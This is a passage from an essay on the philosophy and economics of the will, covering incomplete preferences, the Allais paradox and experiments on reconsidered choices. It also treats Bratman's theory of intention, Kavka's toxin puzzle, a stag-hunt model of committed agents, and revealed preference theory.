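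Her will can still have a numerical form. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that, under the remaining axioms, a single utility function can agree with every preference such an agent has, though it will also rank options that she does not. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can do better. With suitable continuity conditions, there is a set 𝒰 such that

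p ≽ q if and only if EUᵤ(p) ≥ EUᵤ(q) for every u in 𝒰

where EUᵤ is the expected utility calculated with the function u. She has a preference only where all the functions agree. Two functions, with invented numbers, are enough to represent the woman's preferences about Lisbon:

| Option | Function giving more weight to family | Function giving more weight to work | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay near her father | 8 | 4 | 6 |
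| Lisbon | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Lisbon with £500 more | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Lisbon, and her father comes too | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |

Both functions rank the better-paid job above the original offer. They differ on whether each job ranks above staying, so she has no preference between staying and either job. If her father came too, both functions would rank Lisbon above staying. The average of the two is a function of Aumann's kind. It matches all her preferences, but it also ranks the better-paid job above staying. Someone who used it to act on her behalf would move her to Lisbon for an extra £500 a year.

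Critics argue that incomplete preferences also leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose the woman has accepted the better-paid job. She has no preference between it and staying, so she may agree to give it up and stay. She also has no preference between staying and the original offer, so she may then accept that offer. She would then be £500 a year worse off than when she began. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a case of this kind to argue for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

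Unlike the stamp collector's preferences, hers allow each exchange but never require it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that she can protect herself by never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. Under that policy she would refuse the last exchange. Gustafsson's argument rules out this policy by assuming that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still open to the agent. The better offer she once held should then make no difference to her choice.

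The principle is less convincing once outcomes include histories. "Lisbon at the lower salary, after giving up the higher one" then differs from "Lisbon at the lower salary", and it seems reasonable to want to avoid throwing away £500 a year. The money pump is therefore a much weaker argument for completeness than for transitivity. At most it shows that someone with incomplete preferences has to take into account what she has already turned down.

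In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues also reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. They argue that people's values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't all be measured on a common scale, and that a single utility function leaves this out. On their view, an AI system that assumes such a function could assign the woman an exchange rate between her father's company and her salary that she has never had. A set of utility functions avoids this mistake, but it doesn't determine what the system should do when the functions rank the options differently. It may then be sensible to let her decide.

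### What people do when they reconsider

Of the four axioms, independence has faced the most famous challenge. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices, which can be pictured as draws from 100 tickets. The first choice is between 100 million francs for certain and a lottery in which 10 tickets pay 500 million, 89 pay 100 million and one pays nothing. The second is between a lottery in which 11 tickets pay 100 million and one in which 10 tickets pay 500 million, with the remaining tickets in each paying nothing.

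Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second. No utility function fits both preferences. With amounts in millions, the first requires

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). The second requires

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0)

which gives 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100), the exact opposite.

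Savage himself made these choices when Allais put them to him, but he later reversed one and wrote that in doing so "I have corrected an error". Mongin (2017), in *Allais Paradox*, reads Allais as holding that a rational person tries to follow general rules that he is prepared to answer for, and one such rule might be to take a large certain gain when offered one. On this reading, both men would have let a person's considered choice decide the matter, but they disagreed about what that choice would be.

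The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974. As Mongin describes it, 29 people faced Allais's choices, read an argument against what they had chosen, and chose again. Those who had followed the axiom read a defence of Allais, and those who had broken it read a defence of Savage. At the end, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais had predicted. In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the two arguments before making any choice. Their later choices clashed sharply with their ratings. Slovic and Tversky did not know how to reconcile the two experiments and drew no conclusion from the whole study.

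In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six axioms, including transitivity and independence. They presented each axiom as a rule for choosing between unknown lotteries, which were drawn as coloured circles. For each rule, subjects decided whether to have a choice made by the rule or to choose for themselves, knowing that real money could depend on the decision. About 85 per cent selected each standard rule, and only about 10 per cent selected rules designed to be the opposite. The subjects then chose between particular lotteries for which people were likely to break the rules.

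Wanting to follow a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, and those who had not broke it 24 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The researchers then showed subjects each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices, and let them change either, both or neither. Across 468 conflicts, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent. Tiredness may explain some of these unresolved conflicts, since subjects left more of them later in the session, although in the main experiment that trend could have been chance.

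These averages combine rules with very different results. For transitivity, subjects changed their choices in 66 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 5 per cent. For independence, they changed their choices in 34 per cent and dropped the rule in 16 per cent, leaving nearly half the conflicts unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people. Subjects changed their choices to fit the rule they had selected in 31 per cent of conflicts, whether that rule was independence or its opposite, which nobody has a good reason to follow. That makes it hard to treat the revisions as evidence that people accept independence on reflection.

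Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found that subjects changed their choices to fit the standard rule more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second says that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it after one of the others is removed. They confirmed the result for this axiom in a new experiment with 451 people, though the effects were smaller. The person who took the medium slice of cake broke this axiom to be polite, but politeness is no reason to break it when choosing between anonymous money lotteries.

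Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, studied choices closer to a plan for the future. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, in which the prize was an amount to spend each year from age 65. Because independence is hard to grasp, they broke it down into six simpler principles, each requiring a person to make the same choice when the same problem appeared in two different forms. They then showed students pairs of their own answers and asked whether it made sense for the answers to differ. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the procedure.

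Among those 237, inconsistencies between the two forms fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible cases, and intransitive choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. The students may have guessed that the researchers wanted consistent answers. To check whether students would change any answer that was questioned, the researchers also asked about pairs that were already consistent. Students revised only 1.9 per cent of those, compared with 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs.

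For one of the six principles, repeated reflection did not reduce the inconsistency in students' choices. This principle is that a choice at age 50 should not depend on whether the person knows what could have happened earlier but did not. Some students chose differently when the diagram included those lost possibilities. Since expected utility theory requires all six principles, people who stand by such choices have considered preferences that the theory cannot represent with money as the outcome. A utility function over histories might still represent them, if missing a better result counts as part of the outcome.

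*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which regret has a similar effect. One lottery offers a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9. The other offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9, so the first looks clearly better. However, the same random number determines both prizes, and one time in five the first lottery pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who dreads that regret might knowingly choose the second.

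Herweg and colleagues adapted Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to make such reasons easier to see. They dropped the implausible opposite rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let subjects revise all their choices, including those that broke no axiom. They counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up both following and endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if she ended up doing neither. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify about half of the subjects. Of these, 52 per cent intentionally broke at least one axiom, 24 per cent broke axioms only by mistake, and 24 per cent never broke any.

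First choices are therefore a poor guide to what people prefer on reflection, especially when they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. But what people prefer on reflection also depends on which reasons they consider. A student who compares two of her own answers sees a reason to make them match, while another, thinking about the prize she might miss, sees a reason to break the rule. Both students have deliberated, so if we define a will as a person's deliberate preferences, we also need to specify what that person should have considered.

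None of these experiments tested completeness. Benjamin and colleagues assumed it, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had to pick a lottery each time and could not report that they were indifferent or had no preference. If a researcher had made the woman with the job offer choose, her choice would also have looked like a preference.

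## Is willing an outcome more than preferring it?

The woman with the job offer has no preference between moving to Lisbon and staying near her father, but the employer wants an answer, so she decides to stay. She can decide this without changing how she ranks the two options. The next morning she cancels a flat viewing in Lisbon and tells her father she will cook for him on Sundays. She now has an intention, a commitment to do something or bring something about. Some philosophers think an intention is only a combination of desires and beliefs. If they are wrong, someone could know all of her deliberate preferences and still not know what she has decided to do.

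### Choosing between equals

A traveller can take either of two trains home, one through Leeds and the other through Sheffield. They cost the same and arrive at the same time, and each has a utility of 7 for her. Expected utility theory allows her to take either. She settles on the Leeds train. Both trains still have a utility of 7, but she now texts a friend in Leeds to suggest coffee between trains.

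A coin toss could explain why she picked Leeds, but not why she then texted her friend there instead of an equally good friend in Sheffield. When she sent the text, she still ranked the trains equally but was already planning around the one to Leeds. Once her friend agreed to meet her, that train became the better one, and her preferences can explain what she did after that.

This is a problem for the definition of a will as the deliberate preferences that determine a person's voluntary actions, because she takes the Leeds train voluntarily but her preferences do not determine that action.

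It is also a problem for Davidson, who identified an intention with an all-out judgment that an action is best. The traveller doesn't think either train is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) attributes this objection to the American philosopher Michael Bratman. Davidson could say instead that an intention is a judgment that an action is at least as good as any other, but then the traveller could intend to take both trains. The philosopher Eugene Chislenko suggests that someone facing a tie can drift until one option stands out. A donkey between two bales of hay, for example, will soon be slightly nearer to one. Drifting helps less in the Lisbon case, where even an extra £500 a year did not make one option stand out.

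### What an intention does

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) calls people "planning creatures". In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he says they need intentions because deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and because they have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves.

In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He rules out an afternoon limousine because he intends to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he weighs the cab's speed and convenience against its cost. He chooses between these two by preference, but only after his intentions have given him the problem and narrowed the options. When the time comes, he will normally set off without reconsidering whether to go home.

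Desires do not constrain one another in this way. Bratman can want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today without being irrational, even though he knows he can't do both. He would be irrational if he intended to do both.

Bratman uses this difference to argue that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Hitting the target in either game wins a reward, but the games are linked so that he can't hit both. He tries for both because each target is hard to hit. If he hits the first through skill, he hits it intentionally. But if he had intended to hit it, he would equally have intended to hit the second, and he knew that he couldn't hit both. Bratman concludes that he intended only to try for each.

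According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objects that this creates too many states that resemble intentions. It would be simpler to say that the player intends to hit both targets, and that intentions need not always be consistent. Even if McCann is right, intending both to play basketball and to finish the paper would still be irrational in a way that wanting both is not.

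Some philosophers explain this demand for consistency by saying that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Bratman doubts this. He might intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home but not believe that he will, because he knows he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bicycle. He might even tape a note to the handlebars, which would make little sense if he did not intend to stop.

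### Sticking to a decision

People also tend not to reconsider what they already intend to do. Suppose a woman has decided to see a play instead of a piano recital, but finds at the theatre that the tickets cost more than she expected. Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given what the person knows. On that view, she has no general reason to go in if the report is wrong. Bratman thinks it can be reasonable for her to go in even if she would change her mind on reconsidering. Reconsidering takes time, and she may have arranged dinner and a babysitter around the play.

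Whether people reconsider a decision usually depends on their habits of noticing some changes and ignoring others, not on deliberation. For Bratman, sticking to a decision is reasonable if it results from habits that serve the person's desires well enough in the long run. These habits help partly because other people are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who does not keep cancelling.

However, Bratman does not think that making a decision gives someone an extra reason to carry it out. If it did, a man who decided on a whim to sell his house could make the sale reasonable just by deciding on it. *How can intentions make actions rational* (Mintoff, 2022) calls theories that do treat intentions as reasons "commitment accounts". On these accounts, an intention and a belief about how to carry it out can together be a complete reason to act, with no desire needed.

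Richard Holton studies resolutions, which are intentions a person forms to protect a decision from temptation that she expects later. He regards weakness of will as giving up resolutions too readily, and distinguishes it from acting against one's better judgment. If the gym member resolved on Sunday to exercise on Tuesday however tired she was, she is weak-willed when she goes home instead. This is true even if tiredness has persuaded her by then that the sofa is best, so that she isn't acting against her judgment. If she never resolved to exercise but thought all along that she should, she acts against her better judgment by going home, but she isn't weak-willed in Holton's sense.

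Holton's account fits the way people talk about broken New Year's resolutions. It also gives the gym member's earlier decision an authority that Hobbes's last appetite and Frankfurt's effective desire lack.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which someone has good reason to want an intention but cannot easily form it. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) quotes the original. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She does not have to drink it to get the money, which would arrive hours before the time for drinking.

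She would most like to have the money and stay well. But she would gladly be ill for a day to get a million dollars, so she prefers drinking and being rich to not drinking and staying as she is. That preference doesn't seem to be enough for her to intend to drink. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She can see tonight that she will have no reason to drink then, and it is hard to intend to do something she expects to decide against.

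According to Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996), one lesson Kavka drew from the puzzle is that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. They usually coincide, since the benefit of catching a train is a reason both to catch it and to intend to. But a woman who is offered a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin has a reason to have the intention but no reason to drink.

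The paper *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes two possible obstacles to intending to drink it. The person's attitude might not count as an intention at all, or it might be an intention that she could not form rationally, though a hypnotist could give it to her. Either way, intending resembles believing. Someone offered a million dollars to believe that Paris is in Spain would want the belief very much and still not have it.

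David Gauthier argues that she can rationally form the intention and then drink. He assesses the plan as a whole. If she intends to drink and then does, she is ill for a day but richer than if she had never adopted the plan. She can still see this in the afternoon, so he thinks it is rational for her to drink then, and that because she can foresee this the night before, she can form the intention.

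Edward McClennen reaches the same conclusion through "resolute choice", which means carrying out a plan when a policy of doing so is beneficial. Bratman argues that it is reasonable to stick to decisions because people need to coordinate with their later selves. McClennen replies that this reason applies here too, because the woman tonight needs to coordinate with herself tomorrow afternoon.

Bratman's reply draws on J. J. C. Smart's objection to a form of utilitarianism. Suppose a man keeps promises only because the practice has good consequences. He has made a promise to someone dying on a desert island, and he can see that breaking it would do more good. Smart says keeping it for the sake of the rule would be "rule-worship". To avoid a similar charge, Bratman does not defend sticking to a plan when changing it would obviously be better. In the afternoon, the woman would obviously do better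 not to drink.

*On the Rationalist*, another paper on the puzzle, makes a related objection to Gauthier. It argues that he has not ruled out "rational irrationality", where someone may benefit from being the kind of person who drinks, even though drinking is irrational.

Bratman seems to be right about the afternoon, when the woman has to decide whether to drink. McClennen may be right that it would be better to be a resolute person, but she needs a reason to drink, and by then she has already received the benefits of being resolute. Bratman himself accepts that someone designing an AI planner could build in resolute choice if it gave the best results overall. The designer has to justify only the policy, not a particular decision to drink.

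His reply does make resolutions harder to defend, because on a wet Tuesday the gym member may also find it obvious that she should go home. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman later proposed a "No-Regret" theory to deal with both kinds of case, based on how the person would look back on her choice. The gym member will probably wish on Wednesday that she had gone, so she has reason to keep her resolution. A woman who has a million dollars will not regret leaving the toxin alone, so she has no such reason to drink it.

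A utility function over histories could represent someone who does drink. She might care so much about carrying out her decisions that she prefers drinking as planned to changing her mind. But if she doesn't already care that much, she can't start caring at half past eleven just to win the prize.

### Pain at the dentist

People do not intend everything they expect to result from their actions. Bratman describes running a marathon while knowing it will wear down his sneakers. If he intends to be at the track by nine, he will work out how to get there. But he will not look for ways to wear down his sneakers, which suggests that he doesn't intend to wear them down.

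University lecture notes by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) give the example of a patient who intends to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain. The notes describe intentions as "not closed under implication", meaning that a person can intend one thing and believe it implies another without intending the other.

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) developed a logic in which an agent can intend an outcome without intending the side effects she expects. They analyse an intention as a goal that an agent keeps until she achieves it, learns that it is impossible, or no longer has her reason for it. Suppose a patient chooses to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt. She is not committed to being in pain, because if she learned about a new anaesthetic, she would still aim to have the tooth filled but would not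 look for another way to be in pain. The analysis seems to work less well for a patient who could never stop believing that fillings hurt, because she would have the goal of being in pain for as long as she had the goal of having her tooth filled.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a logic with the opposite rule:

If φ → ψ, then Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ)

Here a is an agent, and the rule means that if φ implies ψ, anyone who wills φ also wills ψ. Suppose it is a fact that if the patient has her tooth filled, she will be in pain. Then if she wills the filling, she wills the pain. By another of Olson's rules, nobody wills both something and its opposite, so she can't also will to be free of pain. If the dentist is so skilful that the patient feels no pain, then the pain she willed has not happened.

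Limiting the rule to truths of logic would avoid this result, because it is not a truth of logic that fillings hurt. But Olson needs the rule to cover ordinary facts. The logic formalises Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. In Olson's example, Karli wants to get travel money from a friend by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and hers would not get her the money. To show that Karli's will contradicts itself, Olson has to assume that when Karli wills everyone to make false promises, she also wills the resulting loss of trust.

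The rule is reasonable if willing a world means accepting everything in it, and the patient does accept the pain. But Olson also describes what an agent wills as a purpose she aims to realise, and the patient does not aim to be in pain.

A utility function can represent her attitude if it covers futures that she believes are impossible. Suppose a painless filling has utility 10, a painful one 6, and no filling and no pain 2. She believes that only the last two are possible, so she chooses the painful filling. If she is certain that she will be in pain exactly when she has the filling, Jeffrey's formula gives a desirability of 6 both to the news that she will have the filling and to the news that she will be in pain. But the painless filling's utility of 10 shows that she would rather have the filling without the pain.

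That comparison alone does not separate side effects from means. She would also rather have the filling without driving to the dentist, but she intends to drive there. She drives because it will get her to the dentist, whereas she would keep the appointment even if it did not hurt. Causal tests of what an agent intends rely on this difference. To tell what the patient intends, an observer therefore needs to know both how she ranks the outcomes and what she believes about cause and effect.

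Peet (2023) argues in *Contrastive Intentions* that an intention always involves an alternative. On such a view, the patient could intend to have a painful filling rather than none, without intending to have a painful filling rather than a painless one. This would make intentions comparative, like preferences.

### Agents that stop recalculating

*Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical model that uses "will" in a different sense, to mean the persistent pursuit of a target regardless of changes in costs and benefits. Will in this sense is closer to an intention than to a set of preferences.

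In their model, a state is a complete arrangement of the agents and their environment. An agent with a set G of target states measures its distance from the nearest one:

D(s) = inf d(s, g), over all g in G

where d(s, g) is the distance between the current state s and a target state g. At each step it chooses the action a that makes its expected distance in the next state, s′, as small as possible:

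π(s) = arg minₐ E[D(s′)]

Huang and colleagues tested such agents in a version of the stag hunt, a standard problem about cooperation. Twenty agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid with 3 stags and 20 hares. An agent could catch a hare alone for a reward of 1. Catching a stag required a minimum number of agents in the same place, and each hunter's share was worth 5. Each agent could catch only one animal.

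Some agents, which the researchers call rational, repeatedly inferred from the others' movements what they were hunting, simulated possible futures, and went after the animal with the highest average reward. Willed agents headed for a stag throughout. Their effect on the group's total reward depended on how many hunters a stag required:

| Hunters needed | Effect of adding willed agents |
|---|---|
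| 2 | The group did worse |
| 3 or 4 | A few helped, but too many did harm |
| 5 or 6 | The more there were, the better the group did |
| 7 or more | A few made no difference, and only a large number helped |

When catching a stag took two hunters, the rational agents could cooperate without help, and the willed agents' persistence hindered cooperation. When it took five or six, the willed agents gave the others a reason to expect that enough hunters would turn up.

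In another experiment, every agent in a group first pursued a stag, then switched to rational planning. When stags needed between three and seven hunters and time was short, groups did best if they switched about halfway through. Agents that persisted for too long could not adjust when others were likely to catch their stag first. In groups that the researchers had optimised for total reward, the agents with the strongest will usually received less reward than those with the weakest.

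In these experiments the researchers assigned the targets. They also tested agents that chose their own targets by planning and then pursued them without recalculating. Stags needed four hunters, and the researchers averaged the group's normalised reward over 300 runs:

| When the agents planned | Stag share of 10 | Stag share of 50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| At every second step | 0.577 | 0.700 |
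| At every tenth step | 0.505 | 0.724 |
| Only at the start | 0.510 | 0.782 |

Planning once worked best with the larger reward, while planning at every step worked best with the smaller one. Huang and colleagues suggest that constant replanning makes agents overreact to chance events and abandon joint hunts too early. They also say that commitment makes agents predictable to one another. The second explanation fits the mixed groups better than it fits this experiment. If every agent planned only at the start, as the comparison seems to imply, none of them used the others' later movements to predict anything.

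An agent that minimises expected distance to its target also maximises expected utility, although the two have been contrasted. Let u(s) = −D(s), where D(s) is the distance from state s to the target. The action with the lowest expected distance then has the highest expected utility. An agent three squares from a stag has utility −3, and it prefers a step that takes it to −2. The willed agent still differs from one that maximises total reward from the hunt. It cares about a different quantity, looks only one step ahead, and does not change its target when the prospects of reward change.

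The result for planning once doesn't show that expected utility theory gives bad advice either. The rational agents only approximately maximised expected utility. They based each decision on 15 simulations, and they assumed that each of the others was heading for a fixed target, though rational agents often changed theirs. A perfect planner could have worked out when sticking to the first plan was best and done so. These agents, like most people, could only plan imperfectly, and Bratman's case for intentions starts from that limitation.

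### The cost of thinking again

A defender of utility could therefore say that commitment is only what expected utility recommends when reconsidering would itself lower utility. Suppose that, at the higher ticket price, the play has a utility of 6 for the woman at the theatre, and a string quartet performing nearby has a utility of 7. If reconsidering and rearranging her evening would lower her utility by 2, switching would leave her with 5. She should see the play, and her earlier decision seems to matter only because of the utility she would lose by changing it.

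She may not know the quartet is worth 7 until she has reconsidered, but she could rely on experience. If thinking again at the theatre door has improved her evening by 5 about one time in ten, she can expect to gain 0.5 from it, which is less than the 2 she would lose. A defender of utility can assess habits in this way, and can include the benefit of having friends who trust her to turn up. Bratman would agree with much of this, since he assumes that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires and judges habits of reconsideration by how well they satisfy them.

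Expected utility explains why intentions are worth having, but it does not follow that they are a kind of preference. It can also explain why a shopkeeper should buy a lock, and a lock is not a preference. In the two-train example, the traveller's preferences could explain why settling on a train early was useful, but not why she planned around Leeds before anything made Leeds the better option.

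Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, combine utility and intention in one model without reducing either to the other. Their example is a politician who can keep a safe seat in the House of Representatives, worth 200, or run for the Senate, worth 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses. If p is his chance of winning, running has the higher expected value when

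300p + 100(1 − p) > 200

which is when p is more than one half. The model turns the best course of action into an intention, and this then limits which options he considers later.

Someone acting for another person therefore needs to know that person's intentions as well as their preferences. An assistant who knew only that the traveller gave both trains a utility of 7 might book the one through Sheffield, leaving the traveller's friend waiting at Leeds.

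## Can a will be inferred from what an agent does?

An assistant who books trains for a traveller may know nothing about her except which trains she has taken before. Economists are often in a similar position, since shops record what people buy but not why. When economists infer a preference from someone's choices, they call it a revealed preference.

### Testing purchases for consistency

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without utility, which nobody knew how to measure. He wanted a theory of what people buy that relied only on what economists could observe. He suggested a rule of consistency. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she should not buy the other when she can afford the first.

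Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how Samuelson's programme for eliminating utility later became a way of calculating it. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger version of the rule has the same implications for demand as utility theory. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

Suppose a woman buys only apples and pears. In the first week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys one apple and two pears for £5. Two apples and one pear would have cost £4. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys two apples and one pear for £5, when one apple and two pears would have cost £4. Each week she could have afforded the other week's bundle and had £1 left for more fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, each purchase shows that she prefers that week's bundle to the other, so her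 choices conflict.

Afriat's method confirms that no utility function of the usual kind fits both purchases. Let U₁ and U₂ be the utilities of the two bundles, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the value to her of an extra pound in each week. In the first week, the bundle she did not buy would have saved her £1. If she spent her money as well as she could, that bundle must be worth less to her by at least the value of the pound:

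U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁

By the same reasoning, the second week gives

U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂

Adding these gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible if she values extra money. When a person's purchases are consistent, inequalities like these have a solution, and economists can build a utility function from it.

The general test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, also detects conflicts that run through a chain of purchases, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Economists measure how serious a conflict is by how far they would have to shrink the person's budgets to remove it. The woman spent £5 each week, and the other bundle cost £4. If her budget is cut to 80 per cent, the other bundle would use up all of it, and the conflict disappears. She therefore scores 0.8, where 1 is perfect consistency.

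Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that changed each time. A computer picked one choice and one of its two accounts at random, and the subject received money for the points in that account. The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a subject's conflicts. Younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent.

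Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and other differences. They concluded that the score captures a decision-making ability that applies across areas of life.

More recent evidence makes that conclusion doubtful. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compared how consistently people chose in a risk experiment with how consistently they bought food at the supermarket, and found no correlation. The link with wealth may still be real.

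A high score does not show that someone chooses sensibly, either. A subject who always put every point in the same account would score a perfect 1, even though the other account would often have given her more points for the same chance of being paid. When Choi and colleagues also counted such choices as conflicts, the average score fell to 0.733. A low score does not necessarily mean that someone made a mistake, since the woman buying fruit may have stopped liking pears after the first week.

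### What the agent believes

Even consistent choices reveal what someone wants only if we know what she believes. In an example Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that she likes eating spoonfuls of wasabi will predict her later choices badly. *Private and Public Preferences* gives a political example. Someone who joins a riot against the government prefers rioting to staying out of it, but she may not want a new government. She may join only because she thinks staying out is dangerous.

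Degrees of belief create the same difficulty. Suppose two walkers leave their umbrellas at home. Both give staying dry the same utilities as in the earlier umbrella example, 5 with an umbrella to carry and 10 with free hands. One hates getting wet, which has a utility of 0 for him, but thinks the chance of rain is only 0.3. The other thinks it is 0.6 but hardly minds getting wet, which has a utility of 4 for her. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of

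(0.3 × 0) + (0.7 × 10) = 7 for him

(0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 10) = 6.4 for her

Both figures are above 5, so both walkers do the same thing.

Savage's theorem addresses this problem by deriving both probabilities and utilities from an agent's ranking of acts, but it assumes that an outcome is worth the same to her whatever the state of the world. Suppose a walker would rather be promised an ice cream if it stays dry than if it rains. She may think dry weather is more likely, or she may just enjoy ice cream more in the sun.

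The philosopher Daniel Hausman concludes that preferences can't be patterns of choice, because they lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) replies that economists only need to describe a person's options as she sees them. For example, if Sam chooses wasabi that she takes to be avocado, they can describe her as choosing avocado over nothing. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism" because it refers to people's beliefs but still treats their preferences as patterns in their choices.

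According to Beck, Thoma requires an option's description to fit the agent's beliefs about it and to include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it was present or absent. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. "Coffee before a meeting" and "coffee on a quiet day" count as different options, so her choices are consistent.

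In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz raises a difficulty for an early version of this proposal. Suppose you know that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but you are wrong about which is which and pick up the petrol. The descriptions "taking the water" and "taking the petrol" seem to fit your beliefs about your options, but you obviously don't prefer petrol. Thoma could reply that the description should say what you believe about each cup. It is harder to see what the description should be if you only suspect that an apple is wax. Whether you take it then depends on how strong your suspicion is and how much you would mind getting a wax one.

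Beck objects that the rule about features still relies on preferences without calling them that. If a meeting changes what the woman drinks and the colour of the cup does not, it is because she cares about her nerves and not about the cup. Thoma might answer that an economist could discover this just by watching her on different mornings. But mornings differ in countless ways. As Schwarz points out, if economists describe each option with every detail that someone might care about, the same option never comes up twice, and one choice can't be compared with another. So economists have to start with some idea of what matters to her.

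### Choosing out of duty

In 1977 Amartya Sen criticised his fellow economists for treating a person's choices as a sign of what makes her better off. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. A man acts from sympathy if he visits a sick neighbour because the thought of her lying alone upsets him, and he will feel better for going. He acts from commitment if he expects a worse evening than he would have at home but goes because he thinks he ought to. In that case, his choice shows what he thinks is right but not what would be good for him.

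Hausman agrees that choice and welfare can differ, but he treats commitment differently. He defines a preference as a "total" comparison, which includes everything the person considers relevant, even duty. On this definition, the man prefers to visit his neighbour. Beck notes that the definition also implies that nobody ever chooses against their preferences.

Konya and colleagues' definition of a will fits Hausman's approach fairly well, because it includes any deliberate preference that moves a person to act, for whatever reason. But someone trying to serve a person's will still needs Sen's distinction. Suppose a man is sitting with his neighbour when a nurse arrives to take over. If he came out of duty, he may be glad to go home, but if he enjoys the neighbour's company, he will want to stay.

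The example of the polite person who takes the medium slice of cake is based on Sen's example of a dinner guest choosing an apple. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use Sen's example to show that several explanations can fit the same choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness or trying to win his host's approval, and at the table he would choose the same apple in either case. But alone in the kitchen, a guest who only wanted approval would probably take the large one. Asking him might also help distinguish the two explanations.

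### Are preferences more than patterns of choice?

Many economists hold that choices are the only evidence they should use. Some also hold that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in a person's choices, which is a form of behaviourism. Dietrich and List argue that the first claim does not support the second. Archaeologists may have only pots and ruins to study, but their theories are about the people who left them.

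Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind. They argue from the fact that practically all economic theories of decision-making include something that plays the role of preferences. Scientists normally accept that the things required by their best theories exist, even if nobody can observe them directly, as with electrons. So economists should accept, at least provisionally, that preferences exist too. And since preferences motivate actions, as states of mind do, they should count as states of mind.

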